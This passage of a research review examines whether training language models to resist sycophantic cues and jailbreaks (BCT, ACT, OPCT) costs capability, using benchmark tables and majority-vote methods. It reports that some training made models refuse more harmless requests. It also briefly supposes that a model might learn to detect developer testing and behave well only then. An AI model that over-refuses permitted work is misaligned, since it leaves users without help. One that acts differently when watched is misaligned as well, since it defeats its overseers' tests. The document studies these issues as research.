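| Gemma 3 27B | MMLU | not given | 82.7 (81.9–83.6) | 81.1 (80.2–81.9) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MMLU | not given | 85.4 (84.6–86.2) | 84.9 (84.1–85.8) |
| **Han and colleagues, jailbreaks (other method: OPCT)** | | | | |
| Qwen3-4B | GPQA-Diamond | 40.9 | 39.4 (32.9–46.3) | 43.4 (36.7–50.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 89.2 | 87.6 (84.4–90.2) | 88.6 (85.5–91.1) |
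| Qwen3-4B | IFEval | 84.3 | 45.3 (41.1–49.5) | 68.4 (64.4–72.2) |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA-Diamond | 57.1 | 16.7 (12.1–22.5) | 37.9 (31.4–44.8) |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 80.8 | 57.4 (53.0–61.7) | 59.2 (54.8–63.4) |
| Qwen3-8B | IFEval | 84.1 | 76.9 (73.2–80.2) | 76.2 (72.4–79.6) |
| gpt-oss-20b | GPQA-Diamond | 62.6 | 3.5 (1.7–7.1) | 57.6 (50.6–64.3) |
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | 90.6 | 6.8 (4.9–9.4) | 88.4 (85.3–90.9) |
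| gpt-oss-20b | IFEval | 74.1 | 10.2 (7.9–13.0) | 62.1 (57.9–66.1) |
| **Gautam and colleagues, sycophancy (other method: ACT)** | | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mean of three tests | 43.6 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mean of three tests | 63.7 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mean of three tests | 67.1 | 66.8 | 66.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Mean of three tests | 39.9 | 39.9 | 39.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Mean of three tests | 58.9 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
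| **Gupta and colleagues, sycophancy** | | | | |
| Gemma-2-2B | MMLU | 59.6 | 51.2 | – |

### Knowledge tests after sycophancy training

GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, lost 1.4 points on clean questions after BCT and 1.8 after the self-training control, so the cues themselves don't seem to have reduced its accuracy. The result was similar on TruthfulQA with three worked examples in the prompt, where the original model scored 74% and both trained copies scored 71%.

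Irpan and colleagues found that BCT changed MMLU scores by between −1.2 and +1.8 points. They write that BCT did not harm MMLU performance, which fits the results for the four Gemma models. Gemini's 1.2-point loss is small but may be real, since it is at the edge of what chance could produce.

ACT lowered MMLU scores more on two models. Gemma 2 2B lost 2.4 points and Gemini lost 2.5, both clearly outside the margin of error. Irpan and colleagues say in their discussion that ACT tended to have smaller side effects on MMLU, but their scores contradict this. On Gemma 2 2B, updating only the second half of the layers brought the score back up to 60.0%, though the model then resisted suggested answers 4 points less often.

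As in the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues kept the learning rate with the best combined validation score, which here counted sycophancy avoidance and MMLU accuracy. A run that damaged MMLU was therefore less likely to reach the table. A developer would sensibly do the same, but the scores only show what tuned training can achieve and don't measure how much capability an average run loses.

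### When the user's odd request is the right one

GPT-3.5-Turbo's clearest loss in capability was on tasks where the correct response looks like a mistake. Chua and colleagues chose three such tasks, expecting them to be hard for a model trained to disregard users' suggestions. The model has to end a well-known phrase in an unfamiliar way (Memo Trap), use a new meaning for a familiar symbol or word (Redefine), and copy a text exactly, errors included (Resisting Correction).

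Average accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning, the control, accounts for 2.9 of those 7.4 points. The remaining 4.5 points are more than chance would explain, so training with cues did additional harm. Chua and colleagues suggest that the model learned to ignore instructions that seem misleading.

The individual tasks only partly support this. Memo Trap scores fell by 14.5 points after BCT and by half as much after the control, while Redefine scores fell by 4.6 points after BCT but not after the control. Resisting Correction, the task that most closely matches the explanation, fell by 3 points, which is within the margin of error. Even so, the result suggests a risk in ordinary use, because a user who asks for an exact copy of a flawed text, or who defines a term in an unusual way, wants the model to comply.

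### Did jailbreak training cost Gemini five points?

Gemini scored 85.4% on MMLU after BCT against jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues compare this only with the 84.9% it scored after training on stale data. They give no score for the untrained model in the jailbreak experiments, but they give one of 90.3% in the sycophancy experiments, which would make the loss 4.9 points.

That subtraction is valid only if both experiments ran MMLU the same way, which Irpan and colleagues never state. The Gemma scores suggest that the experiments are comparable. After jailbreak training with BCT, Gemma 3 4B scored 65.9%, the same as its untrained score in the sycophancy table, and Gemma 3 27B scored 1.3 points above its untrained score. If the jailbreak evaluation had used a harder version of MMLU, these models should have scored lower too.

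But Gemini runs on a different system from the open Gemma models, so its evaluation could have changed while theirs did not. Both of Gemini's jailbreak scores are close to 85%, which may be because training on refusals lowered them or because the evaluation was stricter. A real loss is plausible, since the same training made Gemini refuse many more harmless requests, but it is unproven until someone runs the untrained model under the same conditions.

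### Heavy losses in reasoning models

Han and colleagues found by far the largest losses in the table. After BCT against jailbreaks, gpt-oss-20b solved 6.8% of the MATH-500 problems, down from 90.6%. They describe the model's accuracy as single-digit on all three benchmarks, though its IFEval accuracy was 10.2%, or 16.9% when each instruction counts separately.

GPQA-Diamond questions have four options, so a model that guessed would get about 25%. gpt-oss-20b got 3.5% and Qwen3-8B got 16.7%, which lost knowledge can't explain. Models usually score below chance because they fail to give a usable answer, for example by refusing, stopping too early or losing the required format. Han and colleagues don't say which of these happened, but they found that BCT made gpt-oss-20b refuse more harmless requests.

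The training targets are a likely cause. In Han and colleagues' example of a BCT target, the model thinks for a sentence or two, decides that the request is dangerous and declines in one line. BCT trained the model on about 100 such targets for five to nine passes. A reasoning model could learn from them to think only briefly about every question, which would hurt its performance most on difficult mathematics and science.

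In Han and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, some of gpt-oss-20b's target responses ran out of space before reaching an answer, and the software stored them without a separate reasoning section. Training on these examples accidentally taught the model to skip its reasoning, and the model collapsed. The researchers removed the examples, which cut the data from 14,222 pairs to 12,266.

Even with the cleaned data, BCT against sycophancy lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores by 15 to 35 points on the three tests, while OPCT kept them within about 7 points of the original scores. The 28-point drop on MATH-500 in the paper's abstract presumably comes from this experiment, since no drop in the jailbreak results matches it.

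Qwen3-4B, the only one of the three jailbreak models that does not reason at length before answering, had the opposite problem. Its science and mathematics scores hardly changed after BCT, but its IFEval score fell by 39 points.

### How well did OPCT preserve capability?

OPCT did much better than BCT on gpt-oss-20b, but the paper's results do not fully support the phrase "minimal capability degradation" in its title. On Qwen3-8B, OPCT against jailbreaks lowered scores by 19 points on GPQA-Diamond and 22 on MATH-500. With BCT, the mathematics score was only 1.8 points lower, well within the margin of error. OPCT also lowered IFEval scores on all three models, by 8 to 16 points.

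The comparison on gpt-oss-20b is also uneven. BCT made nine passes over about 100 prompts in batches of 8, which is roughly 110 updates. OPCT made five passes in batches of 32, which is about 16 updates, at a tenth of BCT's learning rate. BCT with fewer updates or a lower learning rate might have done far less damage while still teaching the model to refuse, but Han and colleagues do not report such a run. On Qwen3-8B, where OPCT made about 150 updates, it reduced mathematics performance as much as BCT did.

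The sycophancy experiment is better evidence for OPCT. There, OPCT made several times as many updates as BCT and still preserved gpt-oss-20b's scores better. The paper gives conflicting learning rates, listing OPCT's as half of BCT's in one place and five times BCT's in another. If the higher figure is correct, OPCT's advantage is more impressive.

Limits on response length also make these scores harder to interpret, because a model that reasons for longer after training can hit the limit and lose points without having become worse at the subject. In the tests after sycophancy training, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b had a limit of 8,192 tokens per response. Nemotron-30B often needed more in trial runs, so Han and colleagues raised its limit to 62,000 on GPQA-Diamond and 30,000 on MATH-500.

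### How reliable are the flat scores?

Gautam and colleagues write that every model stayed within ±0.02% of its original performance on MMLU and MT-Bench, but their appendix instead reports results on GSM-8K, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, with 500 questions each. The scores there are proportions, so the largest change, 0.013, is 1.3 percentage points. A change of that size is unremarkable on 1,500 questions, so the conclusion that capability stayed flat still holds for the three Llama and Qwen models, even though the ±0.02% figure has the wrong unit.

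The Gemma scores are less credible, and they aren't evidence that capability survived. Gautam and colleagues trained two Gemma models with four methods on two kinds of data, and all sixteen resulting averages match the untrained model's to three decimal places. Some of this training greatly changed the models' answers to wrapped prompts, so identical scores on 1,500 questions every time are very unlikely. The evaluation may have run the untrained models by mistake.

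The test also seems to have gone wrong for some models. Before any training, Llama-3.1-8B solved only 23.8% of the GSM-8K problems and Gemma-3-27B only 39.8%. Models like these normally solve most of these problems when they can write out the steps. The evaluation may have cut their responses short or marked correct answers wrong. If so, it could also have missed damage to their reasoning.

A separate set of MMLU scores from the same experiments is more convincing because it covers runs that clearly worked. On Gemma-3-4B, ACT reduced the biased reasoning rate from 52.0 points to 0.1, while clean accuracy went from 58.4% to 58.5%. On Qwen3-4B, ACT removed the whole effect, and accuracy went from 68.4% to 67.8%. On Llama, AttCT reduced the rate from 20.2 points to 1.6, and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 68.0%. Training on internal activations can therefore remove most of a cue's effect with little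 change in multiple-choice accuracy.

Gupta and colleagues found that none of the four methods lowered accuracy on clean test questions by more than 5 points. This was true even of the Gemma model that favoured the answer D after RMCT, so the measure can miss a large change in behaviour. Gemma-2-2B also lost no more than 5 points after BCT, but its score on a separate MMLU evaluation fell from 59.6% to 51.2%. The exact size of this drop is uncertain because it comes from one training run and was recorded before Gupta and colleagues corrected rounding errors in merging the trained weights. They still report a loss on that test in their final text.

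### Stale targets

Irpan and colleagues also trained their five models on the GPT-3.5-Turbo responses from Chua and colleagues' experiment, to measure the harm that an older or weaker model's responses can do. Gemini's MMLU score fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, Gemma 2 2B's from 61.0% to 52.8%, and Gemma 3 27B's from 81.4% to 79.7%. The other two models' scores changed by less than a point.

Gemini's MMLU score fell close to that of its weaker teacher, GPT-3.5-Turbo, which scored 67.9% in Chua and colleagues' sample. Gemini may have learned to answer like its teacher, but a weak teacher is not enough to explain such a large drop, because Gemma 3 27B also started well above GPT-3.5-Turbo and lost less than 2 points.

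Wrong answers in the data may have contributed. Training on GPT-3.5-Turbo's responses led Gemini to reproduce that model's mistakes, even on questions Gemini could already answer correctly, whereas the wrong answers in BCT's targets come from the model being trained. The learning rate may matter too, since Irpan and colleagues chose it separately for each model and method and did not publish the values.

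Stale data also made Gemini avoid the suggested wrong answer less often, on 81.4% of questions instead of 86.0%. A model that gets a third of its questions wrong will pick the suggested option by accident more often, so the drop doesn't mean that Gemini became more deferential. By the earlier estimate of the ceiling, Gemini was 11 points below its maximum before training and about 7 points below a lower maximum afterwards.

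The stale data in the jailbreak experiment came from models only one generation older, and it did much less harm. Training on it left MMLU scores 1.6 points lower than BCT did on both Gemma 3 models and 0.5 points lower on Gemini, though the Gemini difference could easily be chance. Responses from a much weaker model can therefore do a lot of damage, but those from a slightly older one seem to do little. Irpan and colleagues leave open whether the harm depends on the older model's ability, its style or something else.

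### Learning rate and the rest of the data

The learning rate probably explains many of the differences in capability and cue resistance. At the low rates Gautam and colleagues used, BCT left capability scores almost unchanged but did little against sycophancy on several models. At the much higher rates Gupta and colleagues chose, BCT worked on Gemma-2-2B but lowered its MMLU accuracy. An unchanged score is therefore weak evidence that BCT preserves capability, unless the same run also made the model resist cues.

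In the most extreme case, BCT and ACT left Africa and Mani's deliberately faulty models close to chance on MMLU. None of these experiments plots scores on a general-purpose test against cue resistance across a range of learning rates, which would show how much cue resistance improves for each point lost on the test.

Developers often mix in general instruction data to protect other abilities. Chua and colleagues made it half of their training data, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's MT-Bench score stayed level. But there is only weak evidence that the added data was the reason. Without it, the model scored 8.25 according to the paper's text and 8.31 according to its table, compared with 8.35 for the original model. The 0.06 discrepancy is more than half of the larger possible drop, 0.10.

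There is somewhat stronger evidence that the harmless prompts Shah and colleagues added when training reasoning models helped preserve general capability. However, they did not prevent Phi-4-reasoning's performance on ordinary tasks from collapsing after BCT against prompt injection.

Chua and colleagues used the model's own responses as instruction data, but Gupta and colleagues used responses from other models, so half of their BCT data could carry the same risk as stale targets. Gemma scored slightly below 55% on MMLU after their response-only version of BCT, which left this data out, apparently better than the 51.2% after standard BCT. That version differed in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence that the other models' responses did harm.

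### Why did some MMLU scores rise?

Both of Irpan and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter models scored higher on MMLU after sycophancy training. The largest gains were 1.9 points for Gemma 3 27B with ACT and 1.8 for Gemma 2 27B with BCT, and chance in the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain either. Irpan and colleagues also count BCT's 0.9-point gain on Gemma 3 27B as an improvement, putting it at about two standard errors. That is correct for the standard error of a single score, but the difference between two scores is more uncertain, so the gain could be noise.

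Irpan and colleagues found the gains after ACT especially interesting because ACT never shows the model a correct answer. They speculate that learning to ignore irrelevant facts may focus the model's attention on relevant ones, or that ACT may prepare the model for multiple-choice questions.

The models that learned to resist cues best did not gain the most on MMLU, although they should have if better focus were the cause. After BCT, Gemma 3 4B became about as resistant as the larger models, relative to its starting point, but its MMLU score rose by only 0.1 points. Gemma 2 2B improved by 15 points on sycophancy after ACT but lost 2.4 points on MMLU. DPO raised Gemma 3 27B's MMLU score by 1.5 points, although it reduced sycophancy much less than ACT or BCT did. Chua and colleagues' paraphrasing test doesn't support the focus explanation either, since BCT did not make GPT-3.5-Turbo more consistent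 when rewritten questions contained irrelevant background.

Practice with multiple-choice questions is a more plausible explanation, because the training questions and MMLU share that format. It would also explain why DPO helped. But GPT-3.5-Turbo got the same kind of practice in the self-training control, and its accuracy fell slightly. Gemma 3 27B also scored 82.7% after BCT against jailbreaks, where the training data contained refusals instead of exam answers. If that score is comparable with the untrained model's 81.4%, a small rise can occur without multiple-choice practice.

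The choice of runs may account for part of the gains. Irpan and colleagues picked the learning rate partly for high MMLU accuracy, while the untrained model had only one score. The table also compares two methods on five models, which gives ten chances for a small difference to look significant. Later results are mixed. In Gautam and colleagues' experiments, MMLU accuracy rose by up to 1.6 points on Llama after training with one internal method and fell by up to 0.9 points on Qwen3-4B.

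Irpan and colleagues did not run a self-training control on the same questions, which would separate the effect of the cues from that of practice. They also did not run a test without answer options, which would show whether the gains extend beyond multiple-choice questions. The gains are therefore best treated as small, unexplained side effects of fine-tuning.

### What the tests left out

The tests in the table cover knowledge, mathematics, common sense and following short instructions. The only programming is a few questions in MT-Bench. The tests also leave out long documents and agent work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Han and colleagues list code generation, long-context reasoning and conversational quality as gaps in their evaluation. The effect on Gemini's extended reasoning is unknown because Irpan and colleagues kept its thinking mode off.

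These gaps matter because the training teaches a model to give part of its prompt less weight. Irpan and colleagues worry that a model might learn to ignore too much and lose attention to detail. Exam questions are unlikely to reveal this problem because they are short and nearly every sentence is relevant. In a long contract, however, the decisive condition may appear in a passing remark. Similarly, a programmer's guess, such as "I think the bug is in the parser", looks much like the cues in the training data, and a coding agent that disregards it may spend an hour searching elsewhere.

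## Do flat test scores mean little capability spillover?

One reason to expect little spillover from consistency training is that its target is the model's own behaviour on clean prompts. Even perfect training only makes the model answer wrapped prompts as well as it already answers clean ones. If it gets 80% of clean questions right and 60% of those with a misleading cue, training can raise the second figure to 80%, but nothing in the loss pushes either figure above that. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training "does not teach the model novel good behaviors". On this view, we should expect flat scores on general tests.

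### When training can exceed the clean-prompt level

The argument depends on the target containing nothing beyond what the model would produce from the question alone, which the loss doesn't guarantee. In their safety-risk experiment, Han and colleagues gave the OPCT teacher an extra fact, one that models often know but fail to bring up. The same procedure could presumably teach a fact that the model lacks. They also point to earlier work that improved the student's reasoning with nearly the same method, by showing a worked solution only to the teacher. How much capability the student can gain therefore depends on the teacher's prompt, which in training against cues contains only the bare question.

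Selecting the targets can also raise the limit on capability gains. If a developer used an answer key to keep only the correct clean responses, the model would train on answers more accurate than its average.

Another assumption is that the trained model reproduces the whole range of its clean answers, but OPCT's reverse KL divergence can favor a single answer. If a model picks the right option on 70% of clean samples and training makes it always pick that option, its accuracy on the question rises to 100%, though it has learned nothing about the subject. If the option it always picks is wrong, accuracy falls to zero. Clean accuracy barely changed in the OPCT sycophancy experiments, so any such effect was small there.

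The ceiling describes only what the loss aims for. Training could still have side effects, which may include the small MMLU gains after BCT and ACT.

### Gains and losses that ordinary benchmarks miss

Flat scores also have a more basic weakness as evidence. The general tests in these experiments don't include a user's guess at the answer, so a model that became much more accurate when users guess would still get the same score.

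Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly on clean prompts and 60% when the prompt contains a wrong cue, and that 30% of users' prompts contain a cue. If all the cues are wrong, the accuracy that users get is

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 74%

Perfect consistency training raises this to 80%. The benchmark score is 80% before and after.

But some users' guesses are right. Suppose the model scores 95% when the cue is right, and training removes the influence of both right and wrong cues, roughly as Gupta and colleagues found. The table shows how the result depends on the share of cues that are right.

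| Share of cues that are right | Users' accuracy before | Users' accuracy after | Benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.0% | 80% | 80% |
| 25% | 76.6% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 79.3% | 80% | 80% |
| 57% | 80.0% | 80% | 80% |
| 75% | 81.9% | 80% | 80% |
| 100% | 84.5% | 80% | 80% |

The gain vanishes when the benefit of right cues balances the harm of wrong ones:

break-even share = (80 − 60) / (95 − 60) ≈ 57%

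The number of prompts that contain a cue affects only the size of the gain or loss, not this share. The share also stays the same if training removes only half of each effect.

The consistency training experiments used cues that researchers constructed, so they don't show how often real users are right, which probably varies a lot. A model for specialists, whose guesses are usually good, could become less accurate in use while its benchmark score stays flat. A developer could check for this by adding cues to a benchmark and matching their frequency and accuracy to those in real conversations.

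### Training toward the majority answer

Another family of methods trains a model on agreement among its own answers, but does so to raise the model's ability. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced *test-time reinforcement learning*, in which the model answers each question 64 times. The most common final answer serves as the label, in place of a supplied correct answer, and reinforcement learning rewards the responses that match it.

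The table shows scores before and after training, in percent. AIME 2024 is a difficult mathematics competition, and the average also includes AMC, an easier one.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 | 31.1 → 54.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 | 26.8 → 35.0 |
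| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 | 53.8 → 64.5 |

These gains are far larger than any that consistency training against cues has produced on general tests. The models trained on the test questions, though without the answers. Memorising those questions can't explain all of the gains, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on benchmarks it had not trained on.

Some of the improvement probably came from giving answers in a usable form. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of those of medium difficulty, which a lack of mathematical ability doesn't easily explain. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged about 2,300 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, and training cut that average to about 620, so the original model may often have reached the limit before finishing. But Qwen3-8B still gained about 10 points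 with its thinking mode on and a limit of roughly 32,000 tokens.

### Why a vote can beat a single answer

A vote cancels random errors. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each response is independently right with probability ρ. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show that if ρ is above one half, the probability that the majority of m responses is wrong is at most

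exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

The bound shrinks exponentially as m grows. With ρ = 0.6, a single response is right 60% of the time, while the majority of 65 responses is right about 95% of the time. With ρ = 0.4, the majority is wrong about 95% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy.

BCT trains the model on a single response, so in the first case its target is right only 60% of the time. Sampling more responses wouldn't help unless training also changed the target. RMCT, for example, takes many samples, but only to match the model's existing answer rates. Majority training does change the target, because it trains the model to always give the answer it currently gives 60% of the time.

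Voting can't correct errors that the model makes consistently. If a model has an 80% chance of being right on every question, voting would raise its score from 80% to nearly 100%. If it instead always gets the same 80% of questions right and the rest wrong, voting would add nothing. Wang, Wang and colleagues point out that a model generally can't detect a wrong majority without outside supervision, because a wrong answer can get as large a majority as a right one.

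The first round of votes does not firmly limit how accurate the model can become, because the method takes a new vote as the model improves. On AMC, single responses from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were more than 20 points more accurate than the original model's majority vote. Zuo and colleagues add that rewards can be accurate even when labels are not. On AIME 2024, the majority label was right only 37% of the time at first, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because most responses were wrong in different ways and so correctly received no reward. The 92% overstates how well the rewards guide training, because whenever the majority is wrong, every response that gets a reward is wrong too.

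*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, reaches a more cautious conclusion. It found that rewards based on a model's confidence or the agreement among its answers strengthen the preferences it already has. Performance rose and then collapsed with every such method tested, though training on small sets of questions avoided the collapse. Training on the majority answer can therefore improve a model only so far, though further than training it to copy a single answer.

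*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to combining the two families. It gives a model 4 to 15 wordings of each question and trains it to give the majority answer to all of them. Across 11 datasets, this raised the model's average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 8.9 points. An older method, which makes pairs of wordings match each other without a vote, raised it by 1.4 points. Training on the majority label alone raised it by 8.4 points, so the vote accounts for nearly all the gain. Training for consistency across prompts can raise ability if the target is better than the model's typical answer.

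### Consistency as a general training goal

The argument for applying consistency much more widely comes from Pres and colleagues, in *Position*. Ordinary training judges each response separately, but sycophancy becomes visible only when we compare responses to related prompts. They propose adding a score for such relations to the usual training objective:

maximise: ordinary objective + λ × average consistency score

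The consistency score is high when a set of responses fits together, and λ sets how much weight the score gets. Fitting together means giving the same answer whatever the user believes, in the case of sycophancy, and accepting the implications of what the model learns, in the case of facts. For example, a model that learns that a bridge opened in 1931 should reject a claim that cars crossed it in 1925.

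Training for the second kind of consistency could teach the model to give correct answers it didn't give before, so it doesn't have the same ceiling. Pres and colleagues distinguish between consistency as a goal, as in work on sycophancy, and consistency as a means of improving general ability. In their example of the latter, a model grades its own summaries and learns to write ones it would grade highly. This can work if judging a summary is easier than writing one. The same general formula covers both uses, so the name "consistency training" is little help in predicting how much capability a method will add.

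They also hope that training on some kinds of consistency will make models more consistent in general, much as instruction training generalises to new instructions. If so, training against sycophancy could also improve reasoning. The evidence from BCT is discouraging, since it did not make GPT-3.5-Turbo more consistent across paraphrases.

*Position* argues for research but leaves the size of any benefit open. It acknowledges that a model could score well on consistency by giving bland answers that never contradict each other, and that consistency could hurt performance on tasks that require sensitivity to context. A more speculative worry is that strong consistency training might encourage a model to form a stable picture of itself, which might make it easier for the model to recognise when developers are testing it and behave well only then.

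### Is resistance to cues safety or capability?

How much spillover we find also depends on what we count as capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) warned that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. They wanted safety research to make *differential progress*, improving safety more than it improves other properties.

To find out which safety benchmarks measure something separate from capability, they combined each model's scores on standard tests into one capability score. They then calculated the correlation between this score and each safety benchmark across chat models of the time. A positive correlation means that more capable models also tended to be safer by that measure.

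| Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | −67% |
| Three kinds of jailbreak | −28% to −43% |
| AdvGLUE (language tasks with typos, changed words or unrelated sentences) | +66% |
| TruthfulQA | +81% |

More capable models were more sycophantic and somewhat easier to jailbreak, so developers could not expect to fix either problem just by building more capable models. That supports counting consistency training as safety work. But the correlations cover only models from 2024 and earlier, and they don't measure spillover, which is whether making a model less sycophantic also makes it more capable.

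The contrast with AdvGLUE also calls for caution, because a misleading remark in an exam question is a lot like an unrelated sentence in a language task. The choice of measure matters because accuracy on wrapped prompts rises with knowledge as well as with resistance to cues, while the biased reasoning rate subtracts the errors the model makes anyway. Ren and colleagues found a similar difference between two measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One correlated 95.5% with accuracy and the other 20.1%.

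Later work makes these correlations look less stable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 newer models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one benchmark, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its correlation with MMLU was 0.71 when they averaged accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when they counted only the safe ones, down from 0.85 in their first nine models. Whether a benchmark appears to measure capability can therefore depend on the metric and the models. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, concludes that safety and capability only partly improve together, and that training aimed at safety reduces vulnerability more than general progress would predict.

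Ren and colleagues also give verbal arguments on both sides, though they distrust them. One is that robustness is like resistance to poison, which doesn't make a person more intelligent. Similarly, a model that ignores a wrong guess doesn't know any more chemistry. The other is that poor robustness kept driverless cars off most roads, so making them robust would make them more capable in practice. *Position* similarly favors consistent models because people could use them in high-stakes work where current systems are too brittle to trust. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after users became frustrated with its flattery, so developers have a commercial reason to reduce sycophancy.

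The ceiling matters most to someone worried that safety research will give models dangerous new skills, because it suggests that training against cues adds few. If the worry is that safety research will speed up adoption, the rise from 74% to 80% in the example above should count, even though no benchmark would show it. This second worry applies more to sycophancy than to jailbreaks. Refusing a disguised request for a phishing script doesn't help the model do any legitimate task better, though it may make a company more willing to release the model.

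Irpan and colleagues think BCT could simplify how developers train models, but they don't say that Google uses BCT or ACT in a released model.
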